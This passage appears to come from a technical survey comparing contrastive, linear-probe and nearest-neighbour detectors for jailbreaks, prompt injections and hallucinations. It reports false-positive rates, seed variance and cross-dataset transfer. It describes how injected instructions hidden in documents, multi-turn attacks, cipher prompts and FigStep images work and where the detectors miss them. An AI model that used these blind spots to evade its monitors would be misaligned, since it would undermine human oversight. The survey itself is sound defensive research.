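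The malicious likelihood comes from known attacks, which is a more basic limit. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee holds for the two distributions in the formula, and a new attack may come from neither. Hua and colleagues tested RCS on conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several turns. Accuracy was only 11.2% before they added such conversations to the training data. These attacks resemble harmless prompts, so a score based on the older attacks classified most of them as harmless.

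### Choosing the threshold

A developer can aim for a particular FPR by scoring a validation set of harmless prompts and setting the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a target of 0.1%, ten may score above the threshold. Smaller validation sets can't support such a low target, because even a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 prompts could plausibly have a true FPR as high as 0.3%.

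RCS instead chooses the threshold that maximises a combination of balanced accuracy and F1 (a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught), and JDPI chooses the one that maximises validation accuracy. On validation sets that are about half harmful, both methods give false alarms and missed attacks roughly equal weight, which is unlikely to suit a service where nearly all prompts are harmless.

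A larger problem is that the validation data usually come from the same sources as the training data. A threshold limits the FPR only for prompts like those used to set it. Qiu and Li trained JDPI and set its threshold on WildGuardMix, where its FPR was 5.0%. With the same detector and threshold, the FPR was 42.8% on BeaverTails and 42.1% on TomGibbs. Azov and colleagues aimed for an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data, but got 6.0% on new text with Gemma-3.

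RCS also took its validation data from the training sources, while the harmless test prompts came from other datasets. Its average false positive rate (FPR) was between 10% and 25%, depending on the model, layer and scoring rule. The FPR also varied between training runs. For KCD at LLaVA's layer 16, it averaged 10.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points over 20 runs. A developer who retrains the projection therefore needs to measure the FPR again.

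Hua and colleagues suggest that a deployed detector could use a stricter threshold, such as one with an FPR below 1%, and they take AUROCs near 0.99 as a sign that it would still catch most attacks. That may be true, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee it. If 1.4% of harmless prompts scored above every attack and the rest scored below every attack, the AUROC would be 0.986, the same as MCD's best average on LLaVA. Yet any threshold with an FPR of 1% or less would catch no attacks. Developers should report the share of attacks caught at the FPR they intend to use.

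Changing how often the detector runs can also invalidate a threshold. Qiu and Li chose their thresholds on complete TomGibbs prompts, where the false-positive rate was 10.7% for the linear classifier and 11.0% for JDPI. They then replayed each conversation turn by turn and counted it as flagged if any turn was flagged. The linear classifier flagged every harmless conversation. JDPI flagged 22% of them when it read all the user's turns so far, and 51% when it read only the current turn.

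Repeated checks explain part of the increase. If a detector has an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmless turn, it will flag at least one turn in about 40% of harmless ten-turn conversations. Partial conversations also differ from the complete prompts used to set the threshold.

This result isn't good evidence that prototypes are better than linear classifiers, because much of the difference seems to depend on where the threshold happened to fall. After the first phase of contrastive training, when JDPI's threshold was 0.25, it too flagged every harmless conversation. Its FPR reached 22% after five more rounds of training, with a threshold of 0.60. At the fourth round, the linear classifier had a lower FPR than JDPI (30% compared with 38%).

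A developer can estimate the false positive rate (FPR) more realistically by leaving whole harmless datasets out of training and measuring the FPR on each one separately. Hard negatives also need a separate measurement, because a large set of easy prompts can hide a high FPR on them. A developer who moves the detector to another language model has to set the threshold again.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

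Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 messages are harmless, so even a low FPR produces many false alarms:

| FPR | False alarms | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 100,085 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 195 | 49% |

At an FPR of 10%, roughly what KCD achieved at its best layer, only about one in 1,000 flagged messages is harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, like the one Hua and colleagues used, the same detector would have a precision of 90%. The table overstates precision at low FPRs, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks.

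Whether a precision of 8.7% is good enough depends on what the service does with flagged messages. If it refuses them all, it turns away more than ten harmless messages for every harmful one. If it sends them to a larger model for a second check, that model reads only 1,095 messages instead of a million. Even at an FPR of 10%, the detector would cut the number of messages the larger model reads by about 90%.

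If the second check also catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then at a first-stage FPR of 0.1%, about 90 harmful and 10 harmless messages remain flagged after both checks. This 90% precision assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but a harmless prompt with alarming words could easily fool both.

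## Transfer results for harmful requests and prompt attacks

Contrastive detectors often score unfamiliar attacks higher than harmless inputs, but there is little evidence that the contrastive loss is the reason. In the most direct comparison, on prompt injections, a linear probe transferred better than a network trained with a triplet loss. The published tests on jailbreaks change too much besides the loss to show whether it helps. They also show that changing only the random seed between training runs can produce detectors of very different quality.

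### A triplet loss against a linear probe

In a typical prompt injection, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to write code instead. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built two detectors that check the model's activations for this change of task.

Both detectors compare two activations, one from the user's request alone and one from the request together with the document. In each case, a template prompts the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and the detector takes the activation at the last token before the model answers. If the document contains only information, the two activations should represent the same task.

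The linear probe uses activations from a single layer, subtracting the first from the second and applying logistic regression to the difference. The triplet network learns the comparison, using activations from several layers projected to 1,024 numbers. The anchor is the request alone, the positive is the request with a clean document, and the negative is the request with a poisoned document. A new input's score is the distance between the projections of the request alone and the full input.

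Abdelnabi and colleagues trained on about 418,000 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. The injected instructions were trivia questions, translation and similar language tasks, and general requests, with no deliberate attacks among them. In the test data, the injections were programming tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks, often introduced by phrases modelled on real attacks. The AUROCs on this test were:

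| Model | Linear probe, layer 15 | Linear probe, best layer | Triplet network, best range of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The best linear probe had a higher AUROC than the best triplet network on all five models. Picking the best layer after seeing the test results inflates the scores of both methods, so the first column gives the probe's AUROC at one fixed layer. With its layer fixed, the probe still beat the best triplet network on three models, tied on one and was 0.001 behind on Mistral.

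These differences are small because both methods are close to the ceiling. They are larger in a second experiment on Mistral, where Abdelnabi and colleagues removed the template and trained both methods on single layers:

| Layer | Linear probe | Triplet network |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 23 | 0.997 | 0.957 |
| 31 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

The triplet network put 4.3% of pairs in the wrong order at layer 23, compared with 0.3% for the probe. Its AUROC was only 0.604 when it used layers 17 to 32 together.

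This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the probe receives the difference between the two activations, while the triplet network projects each one separately and has far more parameters. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that training without the template may not have converged, and that the network needs a wider search over layers. A fairer test would train the same network on the same differences with cross-entropy. But a developer choosing between the current methods has little reason to pick the triplet network, which took about 12 hours to train on a large GPU.

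The probe also benefits from a comparison with the user's request, which it makes by subtraction. Contrastive detectors are appealing largely because they evaluate an input relative to something else, and this probe does that without a contrastive loss.

### Contrast pairs that became too easy

Abdelnabi and colleagues first trained the triplet network on triplets in which the clean and poisoned examples shared the same request and document, so only the injected instruction differed. The loss soon fell to very low values, but the network failed to generalise, which is a reason for caution about contrast pairs.

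They then kept each anchor and positive but searched a batch of 2,500 for new negatives, which were poisoned examples that still produced a loss, whatever their request or document. For the first 3,000 steps, the negatives were further from the anchor than the positive was, but still within the margin. Training then added negatives that were closer to the anchor than the positive was. The resulting network generalised much better.

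Contrast pairs rule out shortcuts based on the topic or document, but the comparisons may still be too easy, because an injected instruction may be easy to notice when the rest of the input is the same. A detector applies one threshold to all inputs, so it also has to give a poisoned document a larger distance than an unrelated clean one. The original triplets didn't include that comparison.

### Harder prompt injections

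The near-perfect scores partly reflect the test data. Most of the poisoned test documents come from SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions, while the clean ones come from HotpotQA, whose texts usually have several paragraphs. Neither detector could have learned to use this difference, because both classes in the training data came from SQuAD. The difference still makes the absolute scores harder to interpret, but the comparison between the two methods remains fair.

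A better test of false alarms uses clean documents that contain questions. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-4 to work questions naturally into the text, such as a question about the capital of France followed by its answer. The poisoned documents contained the same questions, but written as instructions to the model. On Phi-3 3.8B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.997 at layer 23 but 0.577 at layer 7, which had scored 0.997 on the main test. An early layer can therefore score well on one test and still fail when the harmless documents contain the same questions as the attacks.

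The largest drop came on about 13,000 non-public examples with longer documents, several languages, unusual encodings, code and subtler injections. The probe on Phi-3 14B fell from 0.996 to 0.934. Prompt Guard, an open classifier that reads the text, scored 0.728, and a proprietary classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. Retraining the probe on that kind of data raised its score to 0.989, so the activations contained some signal that the original probe had missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't report the triplet network's score on this set.

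They did use the triplet network to study harmless text that is full of instructions. On Mixtral, the average distance was 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones. When the user asked for a summary of an old ChatGPT conversation, the average was 1.15, so many such requests would probably trigger a false alarm. Adding an emphatic instruction to ignore any requests in the conversation lowered the average to 0.54.

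This suggests that the network responds to instructions that the model treats as relevant, rather than to every sentence phrased as a command. But its output doesn't show whether the model will follow those instructions. When Abdelnabi and colleagues generated responses to poisoned documents, the distances were similar whether the model had carried out the injected task, refused it or ignored it. This may be an advantage for blocking attacks, because the system can stop an injection before the model responds, but it is a serious limitation for measuring how often a model follows injected instructions.

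### Unfamiliar jailbreaks

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* trained RCS on two families of attacks from the JailbreakV-28K collection and tested it on a third, FigStep, which writes a harmful request into an image. The test set also contained attacks from three sources absent from training and 1,000 harmless inputs from new sources. The table gives averages over 20 training runs, at the layer with the highest AUROC for each scoring rule. The KCD rule uses distances to nearby training examples, and the MCD rule uses distances to Gaussian clusters.

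| Model | Rule | AUROC | Attacks caught | FPR | Lowest FPR in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | KCD | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3 | KCD | 0.930 | 97.0% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| InternVL3 | MCD | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% | 10.4% |

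RCS ranked these inputs well and clearly outperformed earlier detectors. HiddenDetect, which also uses activations but trains no projection, had an AUROC of 0.901 on LLaVA. At an FPR of 16.8%, close to MCD's 15.2%, HiddenDetect caught 79.9% of attacks. However, RCS was not compared with a linear probe trained on the same LLaVA activations, which would show whether RCS needs its projection.

The held-out family, FigStep, also supplies only 150 of the 900 attacks, and the main results combine all four sources. The combined figures still limit how badly RCS could have done on FigStep. The overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for the four attack sources, weighted by their size, so FigStep has a weight of one-sixth. MCD's overall AUROC on LLaVA is 0.986, so its AUROC on FigStep must be at least 1 − 6 × (1 − 0.986), or about 0.92, the value it would have if MCD had ranked every other attack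 perfectly. For KCD on InternVL3, the same calculation allows a value as low as 0.58, which would be poor transfer.

FigStep may not be a very demanding choice either. In another experiment, on LLaVA, Hua and colleagues separated FigStep from harmless image questions with an AUROC of 0.996, using only the Mahalanobis distance to similar harmless questions. That detector had no projection and was trained without any attacks. The task was easier than the RCS benchmark because the harmless test questions came from the same dataset as the training data, but the result shows that FigStep images can be detected even without contrastive training.

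RCS did much worse on the multi-turn attacks mentioned earlier, whose individual messages can look harmless.

Hua and colleagues also tried replacing MCD's dataset clusters with automatically chosen ones. The best setting on both LLaVA and InternVL3 had eight harmless clusters and one malicious cluster. It raised accuracy on LLaVA from 90.9% to 92.2% but barely changed AUROC. They kept the original clusters in their main results because they had found the better setting on the test data. The gain is small, but the result does not support the idea that several malicious clusters help with unfamiliar attacks.

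### Variation between training runs

The last two columns of the RCS table differ widely. For KCD on Qwen2.5-VL, the FPR averaged 17.8% over the 20 runs but was 2.1% in the best one. With the same code and data, someone who trained the projection once could get either a fairly usable detector or one that flags a quarter of harmless inputs.

A detector's ranking of inputs can vary much less between runs than its false-positive rate. On LLaVA, MCD's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.001 across runs, while its false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. Evidently, each run's projection ranked the inputs about equally well, but the scores of new harmless inputs moved relative to the threshold. KCD's AUROC varied more, with standard deviations of 0.035 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.036 on InternVL3 in the rows above.

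Small differences between these results deserve little weight. For KCD at LLaVA's layer 14, the reported mean AUROC (0.964) is higher than the reported maximum (0.962), so at least one of the figures is wrong.

Azov and colleagues found even greater variation when they reran the KCD version of RCS as a baseline for SALLIE, their own detector. They trained three sets of projections for each of three smaller models. The F1 scores over text and images together were:

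| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.847 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.653 |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.023 | 0.418 | 0.111 |

On Gemma-3's text inputs alone, the detectors from the three runs had F1 scores of 0.939, 0.954 and 0.322, so the mean of 0.74 is not close to any of them. The first two comfortably beat SALLIE's 0.850. The third's low score means that it caught only about a fifth of the attacks.

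Hua and colleagues expected more training data to reduce the variation in their results. The projections in the rerun were trained on several times as many examples, and the rerun still included the failed run on Gemma-3. A larger increase might help, but this one evidently wasn't enough on every model.

A linear probe largely avoids this problem. Logistic regression with standard regularisation has a single best solution, so its starting weights don't matter if training runs to completion. Nearest neighbours on fixed activations involves no random training. A contrastive detector is worth deploying only if it beats these methods even with an unlucky seed, or if unlucky seeds can be reliably spotted before deployment.

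### A learned projection against unprojected activations

The same rerun compares RCS with SALLIE, a simpler nearest-neighbour detector that has no contrastive training. Both methods used the same models, training sources and stored activations, and both set their thresholds to allow an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data. On the test data, the results were:

| Model and method | F1, text | F1, images | Balanced accuracy | FPR, text | FPR, images |
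|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, RCS | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.871 | 32% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5, SALLIE | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.875 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Gemma-3, RCS | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 4% | 34% |
| Gemma-3, SALLIE | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 6% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2, RCS | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 7% | 1% |
| SmolVLM2, SALLIE | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs let through, calculated here over text and images together. The RCS figures are means over the three seeds.

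On Phi-3.5, RCS had the higher overall F1, 0.91 against 0.87, but its FPR on text was 32%. These false positives have little effect on F1 because the test set contains 913 malicious texts and only 600 harmless ones. A detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.75. PIShield, another detector in the comparison, flagged every harmless text and scored 0.75.

On Phi-3.5, RCS caught about 94% of the text attacks and SALLIE caught 66%, but SALLIE flagged only three of the 600 harmless texts. Averaging accuracy on attacks and on harmless texts gives about 0.81 for RCS and 0.83 for SALLIE. The methods may rank texts about equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds. Azov and colleagues report results only at the chosen thresholds, without AUROCs, so their comparison can't show which method ranks texts better.

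The validation target was a poor guide to the false-positive rate on new data. RCS had the higher rate in four of the six settings and SALLIE in the other two. When Azov and colleagues also tried the threshold rule from the original RCS paper, RCS flagged 93% of harmless images on Phi-3.5 and 94% on Gemma-3, compared with the 10% to 25% that Hua and colleagues measured on their own benchmark.

SALLIE's better balanced accuracy isn't evidence that projections are harmful, because the methods differ in several other ways:

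| | RCS rerun | SALLIE |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the score | Trained projection with 256 dimensions | Raw activations, or 64 to 512 PCA dimensions |
| Layers | One | An average over 6 to 17 |
| Neighbours | Distance to the 40th of each class | Share malicious among the nearest 3 to 11 |
| Choices tuned on validation data | Layer and threshold | Layers, neighbours, PCA dimensions and threshold |

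SALLIE averages over layers, which could make it more stable even if a projection improved each layer. It also had more settings to tune. The RCS loss may also have suited the new data less well. Its clustering term works when each dataset contains only one class, but two of the training sources in the rerun contain both attacks and harmless inputs. If the loss treated each source as one dataset, it would have pulled attacks and harmless inputs together.

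The earlier ablation by Hua and colleagues is better evidence about the projection itself because it held the layer and scoring rule fixed, and the projection improved AUROC in every case. The most plausible reading of both studies is that a projection trained with labels can improve the ranking but doesn't reliably produce a better detector on different models and data. Neither study shows that the improvement requires a contrastive loss.

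### Which attacks in the rerun were new

Some of the test attacks in the rerun resemble its training data. The training and test text injections are different examples from the same benchmark. The test image jailbreaks are FigStep attacks, and the training data include 6,000 images from JailbreakV-28K, which also contains FigStep attacks.

StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, is a clearer test because it wasn't used in training. On Phi-3.5, RCS missed 17% of these requests and SALLIE missed 39%. On Gemma-3, RCS missed 31% and SALLIE missed 20%. The two sets of image injections weren't used in training either. RCS missed 1% of them on Phi-3.5 and 15% on Gemma-3, while SALLIE missed none on Phi-3.5 and 32% on Gemma-3. RCS therefore caught more of the harmful requests on Phi-3.5 and more of the image injections on Gemma-3, but it also flagged many more harmless texts on Phi-3.5 and many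 more harmless images on Gemma-3.

GPT-4.1-Mini, an inexpensive language model from 2025, did better on text than either activation detector. It missed 7% of the StrongREJECT requests and 1% of the text injections, with no false alarms on harmless text. On images, it missed 33% of the jailbreaks and 23% of the injections, and the activation detectors did clearly better, at least on Phi-3.5. Using an activation detector for text therefore saves the cost of a second model but reduces accuracy.

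Azov and colleagues also tested SALLIE's settings on Gemma-4-E2B, a model they had not used to choose them. The settings transferred quite well, except for the threshold. They kept the number of neighbours, the PCA dimensions and the relative depth of the layers, and stored the new model's activations for the training data. With a new threshold, F1 was 0.79 on text and 0.98 on images. With the old threshold, it was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images.

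### From one dataset to another

Qiu and Li ran the widest set of dataset-to-dataset tests, though their JDPI detector uses a fine-tuned sentence encoder rather than a language model's activations. Within each dataset, contrastive fine-tuning raised JDPI's accuracy from 79% to 94% on WildGuardMix, from 79% to 95% on WildJailbreak, from 71% to 80% on BeaverTails and from 72% to 90% on TomGibbs.

They then applied each detector, with its threshold, to the other three datasets. In each cell below, the first AUROC is for JDPI's prototypes and the second is for a linear classifier on the same encoder:

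| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.986 / 0.987 | 0.980 / 0.981 | 0.744 / 0.741 | 0.831 / 0.841 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.969 / 0.970 | 0.990 / 0.991 | 0.635 / 0.595 | 0.778 / 0.769 |
| BeaverTails | 0.814 / 0.803 | 0.728 / 0.762 | 0.877 / 0.894 | 0.723 / 0.689 |
| TomGibbs | 0.714 / 0.690 | 0.654 / 0.666 | 0.666 / 0.660 | 0.964 / 0.958 |

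Transfer was excellent only between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and those two datasets share some prompts. Across the other ten transfers, the average AUROC was 0.728 for the prototypes and 0.722 for the classifier. Both averages are far below the scores within a single dataset, and the difference between the methods is tiny by comparison.

Some of the drop comes from differences in what the datasets' labels mean. A harmful question with a safe answer counts as harmless in BeaverTails, but the question alone would count as harmful in WildJailbreak. Even a detector that transferred perfectly from WildJailbreak would therefore disagree with many BeaverTails labels. TomGibbs is also difficult because its attacks replace words using a cipher.

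The prototypes' average accuracy over all 12 transfers was 71.9%, against 70.3% for the classifier. Without the two transfers that share prompts, their advantage was 1.92 percentage points. Much of this comes from different thresholds:

| Average over 12 transfers | Prototypes | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| AUROC | 0.769 | 0.764 |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 32.6% | 47.3% |
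| Harmful inputs missed | 26.1% | 16.7% |

The prototypes' largest gain in accuracy over the classifier, 9.6 points, came when Qiu and Li trained on TomGibbs and tested on WildGuardMix. The classifier flagged 82% of harmless prompts and missed 8% of harmful ones. The prototypes had a more useful balance of errors, flagging 35% and missing about 32%. But the two AUROCs were low and close together, at 0.690 and 0.714, so a better threshold could have closed much of the gap. When trained on BeaverTails and tested on WildJailbreak, the prototypes missed more harmful prompts than the classifier, 58% compared with 44%.

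None of these comparisons tests the contrastive loss, because both methods use the same encoder, and Qiu and Li measured the benefit of fine-tuning only within each dataset. In a rough comparison of their accuracy figures, JDPI was less accurate in eight of the ten transfers without shared prompts than it had been with the original encoder and prototypes built from the target dataset. Labelled examples from the new dataset therefore usually led to higher accuracy than contrastive fine-tuning on a different one.

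## Transfer results for hallucination and truthfulness

Contrastive training has even less evidence behind it for hallucinations than for jailbreaks. Four methods train a space in which truthful and untruthful text should separate:

- Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained a contrastive network on sentence embeddings and passed its output to a graph network.
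- Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, learned a "truthful space" from a language model's activations and used it to edit the model's answers.
- Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, trained a single vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), that shifts activations towards class prototypes.
- Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, fine-tuned a text encoder called RoBERTa so that faithful outputs land near their source text.

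| Method | What it reads | What training pulls together | Cross-entropy baseline on the same features | Test on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph detector | Separate encoder (BERT) | Statements with the same label | Yes | No |
| TruthX | The model's own activations | Activations from equally truthful answers | Not in the main results | Yes, for editing |
| TSV | The model's own activations, after a shift | Each answer and its class prototype | Its own loss is cross-entropy | Yes |
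| RoBERTa detector | Separate encoder | Faithful outputs and their source text | Yes | No |

TruthX doesn't classify answers, and TSV doesn't use a contrastive loss in the usual sense. So none of the four includes a result for a detector trained with a contrastive loss and tested on an unfamiliar dataset.

### Two detectors with a separate encoder

Nonkes and colleagues built their data from 2,000 biomedical questions. For each one, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote eight misleading statements and two true ones, and the question's existing answer served as a third true statement. BERT, an early text encoder, turned each statement into a vector of 768 numbers. The graph linked statements whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.85, and the graph network classified each statement using the features of that statement and its neighbours.

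In the contrastive version, a two-layer network trained with the supervised contrastive loss first maps the 768 numbers to 128. The rest of the detector trains with cross-entropy in both versions. The table shows recall, averaged over four classes:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contrastive network | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.483 |
| With the contrastive network | 0.824 | 0.531 | 0.514 |

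The contrastive network added 0.32 to recall on the training statements but only 0.03 on new ones. Precision on the test set fell slightly, from 0.560 to 0.543. Class collapse on the training statements would produce this pattern. The network also adds parameters, so the gain of 0.03 may not come from the contrastive loss.

A vote among the five nearest neighbours in the contrastive space had a validation recall of 0.243, about the same as chance (0.25). Voting favours the largest class, which here is misleading statements (eight of every eleven), but recall should still have been higher if the classes were well separated.

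The labels make these figures hard to interpret. Only one of the four classes contains hallucinations. The other three contain true statements, grouped by whether they came from the original dataset, from Llama with a supporting passage, or from Llama without one. A detector can therefore raise its average recall by recognising the source of a true statement. The researchers also split the data by statement, so statements about the same question could appear in both the training and test sets. They later applied the method to two other benchmarks, but rebuilt the graph and retrained the detector for each, so those results don't measure transfer.

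Yamada and Arase ran a cleaner comparison. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, restaurant descriptions and news summaries that six language models wrote from supplied source texts. The source text is the anchor, a faithful output is the positive and a hallucinated output is the negative. Training minimises a triplet loss plus a cross-entropy loss, and only the cross-entropy classifier gives the final verdict. The baseline drops the triplet loss and keeps everything else. They ran both versions on RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, and on the language model Phi-3.5-mini, which they fine-tuned as an encoder:

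| Encoder | Loss | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Cross-entropy | 78.3% | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa | Cross-entropy and triplet | 59.8% | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Cross-entropy | 74.0% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Cross-entropy and triplet | 67.1% | 70.1% | 68.6% |

The triplet loss made no real difference on Phi-3.5. On RoBERTa, F1 rose by 2.7 points, but the detector also flagged many more outputs. Without AUROCs, we can't tell whether lowering the baseline's threshold would have had the same effect.

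The RoBERTa baseline's overall recall also conflicts with its results on the individual tasks. The test set has 901 hallucinated outputs, including 543 restaurant descriptions and 198 summaries. Recall was 90.2% on the descriptions and 27.3% on the summaries, so the baseline caught about 544 hallucinated outputs on those two tasks. That is 60% of the total, before counting any hallucinated answers to questions, but the reported overall recall is 58.2%. Combining the task results gives the baseline an F1 between 68% and 70%, so the triplet loss may have added nothing.

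The training and test outputs come from the same six models and three tasks, so this experiment doesn't measure transfer either. The method also needs a source text as the anchor, so it can't check an answer given from memory. It suits detecting answers that depart from a supplied document, which is the kind of hallucination Marín expects sentence encoders to catch.

### TruthX and its truthful space

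TruthX reads the monitored model's own activations. Zhang, Yu and Feng gave Llama-2-7B-Chat questions, each with a truthful and an untruthful answer. For a question about whether the model is human, for example, the answers were "No, I'm an AI assistant" and "Yes, I'm Bob". They kept only the activations of tokens that occur in both answers, such as "I'm". This controls for vocabulary more strictly than ordinary contrast pairs, because the two activations come from the same word.

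Two small networks then map each activation to two separate spaces of 1,024 dimensions, with a supervised contrastive loss in each:

- In the truthful space, activations from truthful answers form positive pairs with each other, whatever the token, and so do those from untruthful answers. A truthful and an untruthful activation form a negative pair.
- In the semantic space, the same token from the truthful and the untruthful answer forms a positive pair. Different tokens from equally truthful answers form negative pairs.

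A third network reconstructs the original activation from both. The design is meant to put information about meaning in one space and information about truth in the other. To edit an answer, TruthX subtracts the average untruthful point in the truthful space from the average truthful point, converts the difference back into an activation, and adds it at ten places in the model. The editing direction is thus a difference in means, computed after a contrastive projection.

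The researchers trained TruthX on TruthfulQA, whose false answers are common misconceptions, and tested the edited model on multiple-choice questions:

| Test data | Original accuracy | With TruthX | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, held-out questions | 34.6% | 54.2% | 19.6 |
| Natural Questions | 54.9% | 59.6% | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8% | 66.8% | 0.0 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.7% | 65.8% | 1.2 |
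| FACTOR, expert | 64.8% | 65.3% | 0.4 |
| FACTOR, wiki | 57.0% | 57.2% | 0.2 |

On the five new test sets, the average gain was 1.3 points, about a fifteenth of the gain on TruthfulQA. The direction may partly encode something specific to TruthfulQA, such as the difference between a popular myth and a cautious correction. But editing can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so accuracy could stay flat even if the truthful space separated true and false answers perfectly. Measuring the space's AUROC as a detector on the new datasets would settle this.

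TruthX transferred better than inference-time intervention, an earlier method that edits the model along directions found by probing its attention heads. The earlier method raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 2.9 points but lowered it by 11 to 13 points on the three FACTOR sets. The two methods edit different parts of the model, so the contrastive loss is only one possible reason for the difference.

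### The Truthfulness Separator Vector

TSV changes the activations before the detector reads them. Once the model has written an answer, the detector runs the question and answer through the model again and adds one trained vector to every token's activation at an early or middle layer. It then takes the last token's activation at the final layer, scales it to length 1 (call the result *r*), and compares it with a truthful prototype *μ*ₜ and a hallucinated prototype *μ*ₕ:

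truthfulness score = σ(10(*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₕ)·*r*)

For given prototypes, this is a linear probe on *r*. Training minimises cross-entropy on the score, which pulls each answer towards its own prototype and away from the other, without directly comparing two answers. Most of the learning happens in the added vector. Because it is added before the final layer, the remaining layers can respond differently to truthful and hallucinated answers. If it were added at the final layer, it would shift every answer by the same amount and could hardly change their order.

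Park and colleagues needed only 32 or 64 labelled answers per dataset, plus 128 unlabelled ones that the method labelled itself. They compared TSV with SAPLMA, an ordinary neural network trained on unshifted activations with every label available. The AUROCs on Llama-3.1-8B were:

| | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSV, few labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
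| TSV, all labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |
| SAPLMA, all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |

With the same labels, TSV scored 0.035 to 0.152 higher. Both methods are classifiers trained with labels, so the gain most likely comes from the shift in activations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* uses a similar idea, but trains extra prompt embeddings instead of a steering vector. It also outperforms linear probes within datasets.

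When Park and colleagues removed the vector and kept the prototypes, AUROC fell to between 0.508 and 0.541, and they conclude that shaping the activations is critical. But the prototypes start at random points and move only 1% of the way towards the class average at each update. After the 20 updates in the first phase of training, roughly 80% of each prototype would still come from its random starting point. The low scores may therefore reflect poor prototypes, especially as SAPLMA detected much more signal in the unshifted activations.

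TSV's transfer result is encouraging. A vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one trained on TriviaQA itself. The test didn't include SAPLMA, so an ordinary classifier might have had an equally small drop. How answers are labelled can affect AUROC more than changing the dataset does. The main results count an answer as truthful if its wording is similar enough to a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, TSV's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751 on Llama, although it barely changed on Qwen2.5-7B.

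### Transfer without a contrastive loss

Several detectors with ordinary losses have more thorough transfer tests. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the detector's input features. Each layer of a language model updates a token's activation first through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, which adds information stored in the model's weights. The ICR score estimates which step dominates by comparing two distributions over the context tokens: how much attention each token receives, and how strongly the update points towards that token's activation. A large difference suggests that the feed-forward network dominates.

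Averaging over tokens leaves one score per layer, so the detector for Gemma-2-9B takes 42 numbers as input instead of thousands. A small network trained with cross-entropy turns them into a prediction. Across four question-answering datasets, AUROC stayed at or above 0.66 when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another. The average drop from the within-dataset score was 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA, so the new features improved transfer only slightly.

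*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a drop of similar size. It trains probes on perturbed inputs and adds a stability constraint to the loss. On new domains, these probes scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower than probes trained on those domains.

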